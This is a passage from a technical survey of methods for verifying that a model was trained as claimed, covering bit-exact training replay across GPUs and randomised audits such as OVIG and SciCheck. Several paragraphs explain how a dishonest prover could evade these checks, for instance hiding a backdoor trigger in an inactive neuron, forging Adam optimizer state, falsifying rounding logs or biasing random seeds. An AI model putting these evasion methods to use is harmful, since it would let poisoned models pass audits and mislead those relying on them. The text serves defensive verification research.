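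*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by splitting Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, across two GPUs and then across four. Repeating the two-GPU run gave identical results, but using four GPUs changed the training loss and some of the model's predictions. It changed 18 times as many predictions in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, as in BF16, a common 16-bit format.

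Ordinary software settings can fix only some of these causes.

| Cause | What settings can do | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | Fix the seed | Generators differ between GPU models and vendors |
| Atomic additions | Switch to deterministic operations | Some operations have no deterministic version |
| Choice of method | Fix the software release and turn off timing searches | The library may choose differently on another GPU |
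| GPU model or vendor | Nothing | Different circuits and instructions |
| Number of GPUs | Keep the original layout | The verifier needs an equally large cluster |

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that PyTorch's deterministic mode guarantees identical results only for one release on one platform, and that a driver update can change the results of an unchanged program. In experiments by Srivastava and colleagues, repeated runs on one type of GPU gave identical models, but three types of GPU gave three different models, even with the same software version, seed and deterministic settings.

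A verifier that owns the same GPUs, software and cluster layout as the prover can therefore often get identical results through settings alone. Researchers have developed three other approaches for verifiers with different hardware: recording how the prover rounded, imitating the prover's GPU, and changing the training software so that every machine produces the same result.

### Recording the rounding decisions

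Srivastava and colleagues observe that differences between GPUs first appear in the last digits. They have both parties train in FP64, although the finished model needs only FP32, and round the results to FP32 after each layer in both the forward and backward passes. This usually removes the differences, because they lie in digits that the rounding discards.

Rounding to FP32 fails to make two GPUs match when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two FP32 numbers. One GPU may then round up and the other down, and the two runs start to diverge. The prover keeps a log of its rounding decisions so the verifier can copy them where the two GPUs disagree.

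The table shows the idea with whole numbers in place of FP32 numbers.

| Prover's value | Prover rounds to | Log entry | Verifier's value | Verifier alone would get | Verifier with the log gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4999 | 3 | down | 3.5001 | 4 | 3 |
| 3.3000 | 3 | down | 3.3001 | 3 | 3 |
| 3.0001 | 3 | ignore | 2.9999 | 3 | 3 |

In the first row, the verifier would have rounded up, but it reads "down" in the log and takes the number below instead. The prover must not log every decision, as the last row shows. Both parties round to 3 there, the prover from above and the verifier from below. If the prover had logged "down", the verifier would have rounded down to 2.

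The prover therefore records a rounding direction only if the value is further than a threshold τ from the rounded number, and otherwise records "ignore". If τ is a quarter of the gap between neighbouring numbers, the method works as long as the two GPUs never differ by more than τ. Srivastava and colleagues also search for a larger τ for each type of layer, because a larger τ produces more "ignore" entries, which make the log easier to compress.

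The final models matched exactly in tests of every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs (A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti) as prover and verifier. Rounding from FP64 to FP32 without the log did not stop the models from diverging.

| | ResNet-50 (23 million weights) | GPT-2 (117 million weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Training from scratch on CIFAR-10, 100 epochs | Fine-tuning on Shakespeare, one epoch |
| Time per step without the method | 24 s | 8 s |
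| Time per step for the prover | 28 s | 11 s |
| Time per step for the verifier | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Log per step, one byte per decision | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log per step, packed and compressed | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Decisions the verifier corrected per step | about 25 | about 21 |

The prover thus takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as the baseline, and the verifier 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Srivastava and colleagues describe the baseline only as having no rounding or disk writes. If it already ran in FP64, these ratios leave out the slowdown from the extra precision, which is large on many GPUs.

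Storage is the larger problem. At 96 megabytes per step, the log for the whole ResNet-50 run comes to about 7.5 terabytes. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that proof-of-learning would need more than 140 times as much storage for GPT-2, but this assumes that proof-of-learning saves the weights at every step. Saving them every 140 steps would take about the same space as the log. For ResNet-50, the log for one step is as large as the weights. Almost all of the log is unnecessary, since the verifier uses about 25 of some 450 million entries, but nobody can yet predict which ones it will need. Rounding more coarsely, by clearing the last five or six binary digits of each FP32 number, removed the need for corrections in these tests but made training slower.

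The log also gives a dishonest prover some influence over the result. Srivastava and colleagues consider a prover that knows which GPU the verifier will use. It could find the n values near a rounding boundary, choose which way to round each one, and so pick among 2ⁿ possible models. They argue that this gives the prover too little freedom to insert a chosen backdoor. Models trained on different GPUs differed by only about 1.1 in ℓ2 distance, compared with 133 for models trained on the same data in a different order. The researchers leave deliberate manipulation of the log as an open question.

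The paper's argument assumes that the verifier follows the log only when its own value is close to a rounding boundary, but the published algorithm doesn't check this. A prover could record a false rounding direction for any value and push the verifier's result to the neighbouring FP32 number. The verifier could prevent this by rejecting any correction for a value that is not close to a rounding boundary.

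### Finding the first wrong step

When both parties can reach identical results, they can also find the exact point where a false record departs from honest training. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, the verifier, called an auditor, repeats the entire run, hashes its checkpoints at the same intervals as the prover, and builds its own Merkle tree. If the two roots match, the parties agree on every checkpoint.

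If the roots differ, they search for the first disagreement by bisection, which halves the range with each comparison. Take the tree of eight checkpoints from the first section, and suppose that the prover cheated between C4 and C5:

1. The parties compare h0123, which covers C0 to C3. The hashes match, so the disagreement is in the second half.
2. They compare h45. The hashes differ, so the first disagreement is at C4 or C5.
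3. They compare h4. The hashes match, so the first disagreement is at C5.

The parties therefore disagree about the segment from C4 to C5. A judge with little computing power can load C4, which both parties accept, and re-run only this segment to see whose C5 is right. For a run with 10,001 checkpoints, the search takes about 14 comparisons. A prover that refuses to reveal a hash during the search fails the audit.

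Unlike random spot checks, this method is certain to find even a single false segment. But the verifier has to repeat all the training, which costs more than the original run, and at least one verifier has to be honest. Srivastava and colleagues imagine that a customer would pay a rival training company to do this only if the customer was already suspicious. They tested the method only on single GPUs and left training across several GPUs to future work.

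### Imitating a GPU's arithmetic on a CPU

Hawkeye, a system by Badash and colleagues, adds no work for the prover, who trains on a GPU as usual. The verifier reproduces that GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, and only has to know which GPU the prover used.

Modern NVIDIA GPUs multiply matrices on Tensor Cores, circuits that handle blocks of 16 by 16 numbers. For each entry of the result, a Tensor Core adds 16 products to a running total. NVIDIA does not publish the order of these additions or how the circuit rounds them, so Badash and colleagues worked both out by feeding in carefully chosen numbers.

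To find the order in which the circuit adds the 16 products and the running total, Badash and colleagues fill a subset of these 17 terms with very large numbers that cancel to zero, and make all the other terms tiny. If the circuit adds up the subset separately, the large numbers cancel and don't affect the tiny ones. If it mixes in a tiny number before the cancellation, that number is lost. They compare the result with a second run in which the subset contains only zeros, and repeat this for every possible subset. On Ampere GPUs, the circuit adds the running total to the first eight products, then adds the last eight. On the newer Hopper GPUs, it adds all 17 terms in one stage.

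**Precision.** The next test adds 1, −1 and 2⁻ᶜ, increasing c until 2⁻ᶜ disappears from the result. On Ampere, the smallest value that still appeared in the result was 2⁻²⁴. Hopper keeps one more binary digit.

**Rounding direction.** Once the smallest surviving number is known, fractions of it reveal how the circuit rounds. Write u for 2⁻²⁴. Badash and colleagues added 1, −1 and a fraction of u:

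| Small number added | Result | What the result excludes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5u | 0 | Always rounding up |
| −0.5u | 0 | Always rounding down |
| 1.5u | u | Rounding halfway cases to the even neighbour, which would give 2u |
| 0.75u | 0 | Rounding to the nearest value, which would give u |

The circuit cuts off the extra digits. A similar test showed that it also does this when converting the final sum to the output format.

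To test how the circuit handles subnormal numbers, the researchers multiply one by a large number, which gives a product of ordinary size, and then add 2⁻²⁴. The 2⁻²⁴ is lost more easily than when it is added to an equally large product of two normal numbers. They infer that the circuit carries the subnormal number's reduced precision into the sum instead of restoring the usual format first.

The simulator built from these rules matched the GPUs bit for bit on 100,000 random block multiplications. The tests covered the Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace generations and the formats FP16, BF16 and FP8. Ada Lovelace followed the same rules as Ampere. Random blocks rarely contain extreme values, so the evidence for those has to come from the targeted tests.

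The simulator is slow. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices took between 41 and 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor. An H100, a Hopper GPU, would need about 0.14 milliseconds at the 10¹⁵ operations a second that Shavit's figures imply. Simulating one second of an H100's work would therefore take the M4 Pro about four days. Badash and colleagues point out that an auditor needs to repeat a calculation only once, and that a GPU version of the simulator could be much faster.

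Hawkeye does not yet reproduce a training step. Badash and colleagues have not built it into a model, and they leave convolutions, attention, distributed training and other vendors' chips to future work. The result of a large matrix multiplication also depends on how the library splits it into blocks and adds up their results. In one of their examples, the FP16 dot product of (65504, 1, −65504, 1) and (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001) came out as 0 on an L40S (Lovelace) and 0.0020 on an A100 (Ampere). By the rules they found, a single Tensor Core instruction should give 0 on both GPUs, because each small product is too small to register in the sum. The A100 probably reached 0.0020 because its software divided the sum differently.

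Yang and colleagues have recovered much of this missing layer for cuBLAS. They placed large numbers that cancel, along with one tiny number, at chosen positions in each sum, and worked out where the library splits the sum by checking when the tiny number survives. They then wrote their own matrix multiplications that split sums the same way. On the GB300, a recent NVIDIA GPU, these matched cuBLAS bit for bit on all but 60 of 110,813 randomly chosen FP16 matrix shapes. In those 60, cuBLAS left out the end of a very long sum, which Yang and colleagues report as a bug. Their versions run on the same GPUs as cuBLAS, so a verifier using a CPU would have to combine them with a simulator such as Hawkeye.

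### Fixed-order operations and a referee

If the prover is willing to change its software, the training can follow the same order of operations on every machine. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) presents RepOps, a library built for this purpose. A matrix multiplication consists of many independent sums, which the GPU can compute in any order. Only the additions within each sum have to follow a fixed order, so RepOps spreads the sums across the GPU's threads and performs the additions within each one from first to last.

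This leaves some of the hardware idle, especially for small matrices. Arun and colleagues give several figures for how much longer large matrix multiplications take, from under 30% to about 70%. Multiplying matrices of size 256 takes about 200% longer. Training Llama-1B, a language model with a billion weights, took 67% longer than normal on an A100 and 374% longer on a T4, an older GPU with less memory. DistilBERT, which has 66 million weights, took 258% longer on the T4 and 312% longer on the A100. This version of RepOps supported only FP32 and one GPU at a time.

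The library supports a protocol called refereed delegation, in which a client gives the same job to two or more companies that do not trust each other. If their results match, the client accepts them. If the results differ, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong. The honest company always wins the dispute, but if all the companies collude, the client accepts a false result.

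In the first phase of the search, the companies send the referee hashes of N checkpoints spread across the run. The referee finds the first checkpoint where the hashes differ, and the companies re-run only the segment before it, now with N checkpoints inside that segment. They repeat this until they have narrowed the disagreement to a single training step. With N = 20, each company repeats 1/20 + 1/400 + … of the run, or just over 5%. With N = 100, it repeats about 1%, but the saved checkpoints take up several terabytes for a model with 8 billion weights.

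In the second phase, the companies divide the disputed step into its individual operations, such as one matrix multiplication or one addition. For each operation, they hash a description that includes the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The hash of the checkpoint is the Merkle root of these descriptions, so neither company can change its account between the two phases. The referee then looks at the first operation on which they differ:

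- If the companies describe different operations, the referee compares them with the client's specification.
- If the inputs differ, the referee asks for a Merkle proof that the input came from the agreed checkpoint or from an earlier operation.
- If only the outputs differ, the referee computes that one operation itself.

Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model, whereas the judge in Srivastava and colleagues' scheme must repeat at least one whole training step. The client still pays for the training at least twice, plus the extra time RepOps takes.

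Arun and colleagues also criticize the rounding log because it works only if differences between GPUs always stay within the extra digits, which nobody can guarantee, and because it requires training in a higher precision when most developers want a lower one. RepOps would avoid both problems, but it supported only FP32, so it did not yet offer low-precision training.

### Reproducible training of large models

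Gensyn, the company where most of the Verde team worked, has since removed several of these limits. Donaghy and colleagues trained OPEN-1B, a 1.6-billion-weight language model, entirely with an extended version of RepOps. Anyone can repeat a step of its training on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and get identical bits.

To make training repeat bit for bit, the software handles each cause of divergence separately. It adds numbers in the same order everywhere, never merges a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, and replaces subnormal numbers with zero, because Apple's GPUs already do. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, so dividing the work differently does not change it. The training data form a single numbered sequence, and a cluster of R GPUs gives item m to GPU number m mod R, so changing the number of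 GPUs affects only which one loads each item. The GPUs also combine their gradients in a fixed order that a single machine can repeat one addition at a time.

All this makes training much slower. According to Rhyner and colleagues, OPEN-1B's method takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary BF16 training.

Rhyner and colleagues avoid most of this overhead by making the order of addition irrelevant. Their system, CertiSum, works with MXFP4, whose values are 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6, multiplied by a scale that each block of 32 numbers shares. If every block has the same scale, each product is a whole number of quarter-units, at most 144. FP32 can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly, so it could add more than 116,000 such products without rounding. Without rounding, the sum is the same in any order and on any vendor's hardware.

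Real blocks have different scales, which uses up some of the available digits. CertiSum therefore computes an upper bound on the sum of the products' absolute values. If the bound is less than 2²⁴ times the smallest unit involved, every partial sum is exact and the ordinary fast result is safe to use. Otherwise, CertiSum recomputes the entry with slower, exact arithmetic. In 200 steps of training Qwen3-8B, 99.2% of matrix entries needed no more digits than FP32 has. Some operations rarely pass the test, so CertiSum always uses exact arithmetic for them. These operations account for 46% to 68% of the matrix arithmetic in a step.

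The 200-step run gave identical weights and optimizer states on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, and for several ways of dividing the work among AMD GPUs. On models with 8 to 14 billion weights, CertiSum added 11.8% to 60.5% to the time per step for larger inputs, and up to 77.3% for smaller ones. For the larger inputs, 4-bit training with CertiSum still took less time than ordinary BF16 training, because 4-bit arithmetic is much faster. Two hundred steps are a small part of a full training run, and the method depends on the narrow range of 4-bit values.

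| System | Changes that leave the result identical | Time added to training | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding log (Srivastava and colleagues) | Another type of NVIDIA GPU | 20–40% for the prover | 117 million weights, one GPU |
| RepOps, 2025 version (Arun and colleagues) | Another type of NVIDIA GPU | 67–374% for Llama-1B | Fine-tuning with 8 billion weights, one GPU |
| RepOps, 2026 version (Donaghy and colleagues) | Another vendor or another number of GPUs | 420–580% | Full run, 1.6 billion weights |
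| CertiSum (Rhyner and colleagues) | Another vendor or another number of GPUs | 12–77% | 200 steps, 8 billion weights |

Developers of the largest models want repeatable training for their own reasons, chiefly to find bugs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes deterministic operations for the company's whole training system, with little loss of speed. DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own matrix library. According to Yang and colleagues, it also replaced atomic additions in the backward pass with separate buffers, which the GPU adds in a fixed order. These changes make runs repeat within DeepSeek's own system, which would help a verifier with the same GPUs. In its published description, DeepSeek does not claim identical results on other vendors' hardware.

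Work on running finished models has made similar progress. The ReproFuse system, from *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), gives identical results for a model's linear layers on three types of GPU. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* concludes that making large models repeat exactly is an engineering problem, not a fundamental limit. The evidence supports this, but so far OPEN-1B, which is small by current standards, is the only model whose full training run can be repeated on other vendors' hardware.

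### Replacing the threshold with a hash

When training repeats exactly, the verifier doesn't have to decide how large an error to accept. It hashes the result of its re-run and compares that hash with the one the prover committed to, so the prover doesn't have to send the checkpoint at the end of the segment. Jia and colleagues rejected Merkle trees on the grounds that the two parties' hashes would never match, but that objection doesn't apply here.

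The spoofs that divided the path to a stolen model into thousands of tiny updates relied on staying below the acceptance threshold, so they no longer work when the threshold is zero. The forger now needs data and settings that lead from one checkpoint to exactly the next, in all 270,000 of ResNet-20's weights. A learning rate close to zero leaves the weights almost unchanged, so their hash won't match that of the next checkpoint on the forger's path. Altering images until their gradient nearly vanishes fails for the same reason.

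Exact comparison also exposes small changes to the data. If the verifier tolerates small differences, a prover might add a few undeclared examples to a segment and stay within the permitted error. Donaghy and colleagues stress this risk because a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. When training repeats exactly, even one extra example will almost certainly change the final bits. The verifier still has to re-run the segment that contains the example to detect it, and a forged record made entirely of genuine updates would still pass.

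A hash does not show how far apart two results are, so one bit flipped by a faulty chip causes the same mismatch as an invented checkpoint. Re-running the segment on a second machine would often settle whether the verifier's hardware was at fault.

The prover has to prepare for exact checking before it starts training. Its transcript must include the GPU model, the software versions and how it divided the work among GPUs, unless its software produces the same result regardless of these. If the run used ordinary atomic additions, the result also depends on the order in which threads performed them, which nobody recorded.

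## Audits of random intervals that tolerate small errors

Many developers cannot offer bit-exact replay because they rent whatever GPUs are available or use fast software whose results vary slightly between machines. Two protocols from 2026, OVIG and SciCheck, suit these developers because they accept small numerical differences. Both draw segments only after the prover has committed to its checkpoints. OVIG is for companies that pay an outside provider to fine-tune an open model (train it further on new data), and SciCheck is for scientists who want a colleague to confirm a training run.

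### A task that fixes every batch in advance

In *OVIG*, by Su, Yao and colleagues, the model's owner publishes the whole task before the provider starts. The task includes the starting model, dataset, optimizer, learning rates, random seeds, data order, total number of steps and number of steps per segment. The owner also makes the model and dataset public, with only their Merkle roots on the blockchain. Anyone can then work out every batch of the run before it begins.

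The provider acts as the prover and saves the training state at the end of every segment. After the last step, it posts two Merkle roots, one for the final model and one for the ordered list of saved states. Each state appears in the list once, so the state that closes one segment also opens the next, and the prover cannot join segments from different runs. The verifier also checks both ends of the list, which Su and colleagues call trajectory anchors. The first state must match the published starting model, and the last must match the model the prover returns. If the task trains only some of the weights, the rest must match the starting model.

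The seed for the random draw is

seed = H("audit" ‖ root of final model ‖ root of states ‖ later randomness),

where ‖ joins items end to end. The last item is a block hash or a value from a public randomness beacon that appears after the prover commits. A committee with an odd number of members acts as the verifier. Each member re-runs all the drawn segments on its own hardware, and the majority decides. If one drawn segment fails, the prover loses its payment and some or all of a deposit.

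### Comparing gradients instead of weights

Proof-of-learning compares two sets of weights directly, while OVIG compares the gradients computed from them on the same batch. An OVIG committee member computes one gradient at the weights from its own re-run and another at the weights that the prover committed. It then finds the difference between the two gradients for every weight and computes 23 percentiles of these differences, from the 1st to the 100th. It does the same for the differences relative to the size of the gradient. The segment passes only if all 46 values are within published limits.

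Su and colleagues prefer gradients because they reflect how much a change in the weights matters to the training objective. If two sets of weights differ by a small displacement ΔW, their gradients differ by about H·ΔW, where H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves. A displacement along a steeply curved direction therefore changes the gradient more than an equally long one along a flat direction. They use percentiles because a single distance can hide a large error that affects only a few weights.

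This signal misses some changes to the weights. If the loss on the checking batch is completely flat in some direction, moving the weights any distance in that direction leaves the gradient unchanged. Suppose a neuron stays inactive for every example in the batch, which the prover knows in advance because the task is public. The prover could change the neuron's weights so that it responds to a secret trigger, and the gradient for those weights would still be zero. The altered state could then pass even if the committee re-ran that segment. Comparing the weights directly would expose the change. Su and colleagues claim only to catch deviations that show up in the gradient, and they did not test this kind of attack.

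To set the limits, the owner or a service it hires runs a short honest stretch of training, such as five segments, on several types of GPU. It records the largest difference for each weight, takes percentiles of these differences and multiplies them by three. Much the same team had used such measured limits in *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) to check inference by trained models. For transformers, they found the limits 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst case that floating-point arithmetic allows.

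Committee members can also save time by sampling the weights. For a matrix with 24.9 million weights, computing percentiles from 200,000 random entries instead of all of them cut the time from 7.3 seconds to 0.035. The percentiles barely changed, but a sample this size would miss a difference confined to 100 entries about 45% of the time.

### How OVIG performed against cheating

The tests covered the language models Qwen3-4B and BERT-large, the image classifier ResNet-152 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. They ran on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. Most runs trained only a small part of the model. For Qwen3-4B, this was usually a single matrix of about 25 million weights.

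With limits taken from the first 100 steps and no safety factor, the check rejected at most 0.43% of the next 3,000 honest steps. Su and colleagues also reused limits, with the safety factor of three, after changing the dataset, text length, trained layers or GPU. The check then rejected 0.055% of honest segments on average. The highest rate was 1.1%, when they applied limits from a mathematics dataset to general instructions. If the failures are independent, an audit of 25 segments would reject 1.4% of honest provers at the average rate and 24% at the highest.

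Four of the simulated cheats were shortcuts or tampering that ignored the limits:

- using nine of the ten parts of each batch
- reusing an old gradient
- training in FP16 while claiming FP32
- changing one token of the text, or 10% of an image.

In each test, the prover cheated in 200 of 1,000 segments, which were between one and 4,000 steps long. The check rejected all the false segments and none of the honest ones. For false segments of one step, the differences exceeded the limits by a factor that averaged between about 700 and 2 million.

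A fifth cheat was designed to stay within the limits. The prover added λ times a second gradient to its updates to push the model towards chosen wrong answers, and used the largest λ that would pass. For each model, Su and colleagues picked 100 examples on which its two leading answers were nearly tied. Without any check, the attack changed the model's answers on 86% of these examples for Qwen3-4B and on all of them for ResNet-152 and BERT-large. Under OVIG it changed none. The table compares several checks on Qwen3-4B.

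| Check | Largest λ that passed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization tests (Choi and colleagues) | about 1 | 86% |
| Comparing the behaviour of several replicas | about 0.1 | 64% |
| Distance between weights, one-step segments | about 0.0001 | 0% |
| OVIG, one-step segments | about 0.000001 | 0% |

Longer segments widened the gap. With 2,000 steps, every attack on Qwen3-4B succeeded against the check on distance between weights, while none succeeded against OVIG. The distance check used a fixed threshold, so the comparison does not cover the relative threshold that Fang and colleagues proposed. Ordinary benchmarks also failed to reveal the attack. In separate runs of 10,000 steps, it changed all ten chosen answers on each of two models but moved overall accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

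### Committees and deposits

These detection rates apply only to segments that the committee re-runs. At an audit rate of 5%, a prover that tampers with one segment escapes detection 95% of the time, so OVIG relies on the deposit to make cheating unprofitable.

Let p be the chance of catching the cheat and f the chance of rejecting an honest prover. Let S be the computing cost that the cheat saves, V any private benefit from it and R the payment for the job. Cheating does not pay if the prover stands to lose more than

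(S + (1 − p)·V) / (p − f) − R.

Su and colleagues calculated the deposit for a run of a million steps on the 24.9-million-weight matrix, with five committee members and segments of 2,000 steps. It came to $2,436 at an audit rate of 1%, $493 at 5% and $256 at 10%. These figures equal about $24 divided by the audit rate, plus the committee's costs, with no allowance for false rejections. Using their own estimate of 0.5% for f would roughly double the deposit at the 1% rate. A private benefit can raise the deposit far more. If a hidden backdoor were worth $10,000 to the prover, the deposit at the 5% rate would have to exceed $200,000.

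At that rate, the committee re-runs 25 of the 500 segments, which adds a reported overhead of 14.3% to training. The five members each repeat 5% of the steps, so the overhead would be about 25% if re-run steps took as long as the original ones. The reported figure implies that they took little more than half as long. The prover keeps 46 GiB of states, compared with 91 TiB if it saved one at every step, and sends each member about 4.5 GiB. These sizes are for plain gradient descent. An optimizer such as Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight, would roughly triple them. Su and colleagues calculate that the rounding log of Srivastava and colleagues would need more than 1,100 times as much storage for this job.

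The verdict also depends on an honest majority of committee members, and Su and colleagues leave the choice of members to other protocols. If 20% of the candidates were corrupt, a random committee of five would have a corrupt majority 5.8% of the time, and if 30% were corrupt, 16% of the time. Members also have a motive to skip the work, because most provers will be honest and a member who always votes to accept will usually be right.

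### Deleting the segments that nobody drew

In SciCheck, a scientist experiments freely and posts a blueprint only for a run that they want a colleague to verify. The blueprint fixes the dataset, model design and training settings. During the run, the scientist records each segment of 50 steps, including its opening state, the examples in each batch and the closing weights. At the end of every epoch, the scientist puts the Merkle root of that epoch's records on a ledger.

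Once the draw for that epoch appears, the scientist deletes every segment it did not pick. The disk therefore never holds more than one epoch of checkpoints plus the segments already drawn. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that, for networks with 300,000 weights, this cuts peak storage from 2,312 to 140 megabytes in a simple layered network, from 292 to 60 in an image classifier, and from 697 to 74 in an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input.

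As described earlier, drawing segments during the run lets a prover who has seen the last draw fabricate the rest of the run without being caught. With k draws spread at random over the run, the stretch after the last one averages 1/(k + 1) of the whole, or about 9% with ten draws. Nguyen and colleagues suggest choosing each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that the draws in one epoch give no information about later ones. They tested neither the weakness nor this fix, because their experiments fixed all the draws at the start and did not use a real ledger. OVIG avoids the problem by drawing only after the whole run, but its prover has to keep every saved state until then.

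SciCheck's relative error is

error = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖,

where w is the opening weights, w′ the committed closing weights and ŵ the closing weights from the re-run. The verifier re-runs segments of its own training and sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error it finds. For the image classifier, whose operations do not repeat exactly on a GPU, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.05, an accepted update points within 3° of the re-run's. At 0.84, it can be up to 57° away.

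### What the statistical tests add

Nguyen and colleagues also designed a test that needs no checkpoints. The scientist reports 15 or 16 statistics for every batch, such as the loss and the length of the gradient. The verifier trains a reference model under the same blueprint on about 30% of the scientist's data, then trains a small neural network on the reference model's statistics to detect unusual stretches in the scientist's statistics. A simpler test checks whether statistics repeat from one epoch to the next.

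Another test measures the "effective signal", the square of the average gradient entry divided by the average squared entry. It targets a saboteur who reverses the sign of some entries. Flipping a share s of the signs leaves the squares unchanged but multiplies the average by 1 − 2s, and so the signal by (1 − 2s)². Flipping 10% of the signs leaves 64% of the signal, and flipping 30% leaves 16%. The verifier rejects a run whose signal is below 40% of the verifier's own, which should catch flips of more than about 14–18% of the signs. In the experiments, the test caught every case where 30% or more of the signs were flipped. At 10%, it caught 29% of cases for the image classifier and none for the other two networks.

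These tests are not sufficient on their own, because the scientist supplies the statistics. A forger can replay genuine statistics, as described earlier, or submit statistics from a separate honest run. Given one fabricated run and one honest run, the detectors rated the fabricated one as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Nguyen and colleagues propose recomputing the statistics during each re-run, which would tie them to the committed checkpoints.

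The main experiment covered 1,620 runs of the three networks. The simulated cheats flipped gradient signs, corrupted part of the training data or fabricated part of the run. SciCheck rejected every run with flipped signs or corrupted data, since these cheats altered every segment, but missed some of the fabricated runs, at the rates given earlier. It also rejected 4.4% of honest image-classifier runs and none of the other honest runs. Re-running segments alone performed as well as the full system for two networks and slightly better for the image classifier, where the signal test added false alarms.

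The statistics are most useful when no checkpoints exist, but even then, tests based on them detect cheating poorly. With settings chosen to reject fewer than 5% of honest runs, the tests had F1 scores of 0.56, 0.43 and 0.61 on the three networks. F1 combines the share of cheats caught with the share of rejections that were correct, and rejecting every run would score 0.40. The reference run also makes verification slow. Checking one submission took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, although re-running its ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds.

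### Where the random draw comes from

Audits outside machine learning also draw random samples after the audited party has published. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a procedure based on the randomness beacon of the US standards institute NIST. The party under audit publishes a statement S, and the seed is the hash of S and a later beacon value, much as in OVIG. The beacon issues 512 random bits a minute, according to *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025). An auditor can also combine several sources bit by bit. The result is random as long as at least one source is random and nobody can choose the value of one source after seeing the others.

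Block hashes, which both protocols allow, are riskier because the people who produce the blocks may influence them. Ethereum's built-in randomness has a similar weakness. Participants commit to secret numbers and reveal them in turn, so the last one can see the result before deciding whether to reveal. *Pseudo-MDPs* (2025) calculates that whoever controls the last k blocks in a round can choose among 2ᵏ seeds. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (2026) describes the weakness as well known and the financial incentive to exploit it as large. If a false training record has a 5% chance of escaping detection with one seed, a choice of eight seeds raises that chance to 34%, and 32 seeds to 81%. A block hash may be even easier to influence, since whoever assembles the block can vary its contents.

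Even a perfect beacon fails if the prover can commit more than once. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, study this problem for proofs that a language model produced a given answer. When the draw depended only on the prover's own commitment, a forger could search for a favourable draw at 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on GPT-2. They therefore require an outside service to record exactly one commitment for each job before the random value appears. A forger who could register many commitments and submit the luckiest, or choose which beacon value to use, would regain the advantage. Liu and Sharma, by contrast, derive their draws from the prover's own record, which also matters for quantum attackers.

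SciCheck lets a rejected scientist post a new blueprint and try again. A forger who fabricates a tenth of a run has a 35% chance of passing a single attempt and a 72% chance of passing at least one of three. The ledger records every verdict, so anyone relying on the result should count the failures too.

### Which spoofs the two designs answer

| | OVIG | SciCheck |
|---|---|---|
| When the randomness arrives | Once, after the whole run | After each epoch |
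| What the prover keeps on disk | Every saved state until the audit | One epoch, plus the drawn segments |
| Who needs the training data | Everyone, since the task is public | The verifier |
| Whom the result depends on | An honest majority of the committee | One honest verifier |
| Largest tests | Part of a 4-billion-weight model | 500,000 weights |

Both designs defeat the decoy attack on proof-of-learning because they draw segments at random after the commitment. Both also block forgeries that use tiny learning rates. OVIG's public task fixes the rate, and in SciCheck such a forgery has a relative error of about 1 or more, above every tolerance tested. A forger cannot invent training data under either protocol, though in SciCheck it can still choose which genuine examples go into each batch. These conclusions are inferred from the designs, as neither team ran the published spoofs against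 its own protocol.

SciCheck has a more serious gap, which is that it doesn't check the optimizer state at the end of a segment. Nguyen and colleagues trained with Adam, which moves each weight in proportion to a running average of its past gradients, divided by the square root of a running average of their squares. The scientist commits both averages at the start of a segment, but the verifier compares only the weights at the end, so a forger could invent the averages. If the forger made both enormous, the real gradients would hardly affect the re-run, and the forger could move the weights anywhere by choosing the ratio between the averages. Every segment could then pass with genuine data and almost no training, whatever the tolerance. The commitment at each join between segments therefore has to include the optimizer state, because checking that the weights match there would not prevent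 this.

OVIG's list of states includes the optimizer state, and the committee compares it after each re-run. But Su and colleagues exclude attacks on it from their scope, so nobody has tested how tight that comparison needs to be.

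## Committing to every step of a large run

If the prover committed to its state after every training step, a verifier could check single steps instead of whole segments. The commitments would also cover the optimizer state at every join, which SciCheck leaves out. The obstacle is the size of the state, which is about 24 gigabytes for a model with 2 billion FP32 weights, including Adam's running averages.

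Gan and Ghodsi (2025) describe *Sentry*, a system that detects tampering with downloaded models. They report that the 1.6 billion weights of GPT2-XL take 34 seconds to save to a file and up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor. In one fine-tuning test described below, a training step on a model five times as large took only half a second. Sentry cuts the weights into 8-kilobyte blocks, hashes the blocks in parallel on the GPU and combines the hashes there in a Merkle tree. For GPT2-XL this was up to 269 times faster than the processor, which would cut the 26 seconds to about a tenth of a second. At that speed, hashing the 24-gigabyte state would still add about 0.4 seconds to every step.

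Saving the state less often shifts the work to the re-runs. *OVIG* commits once per segment, so a verifier who doubts one step has to repeat the whole segment. Liu and Sharma write this trade-off as a formula. Suppose copying the state takes time γ, a training step takes time ε, and the verifier challenges a share p of the steps. If the prover saves the state every N steps, the average extra time per step is

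γ/N + ½ · ε · p · (N − 1).

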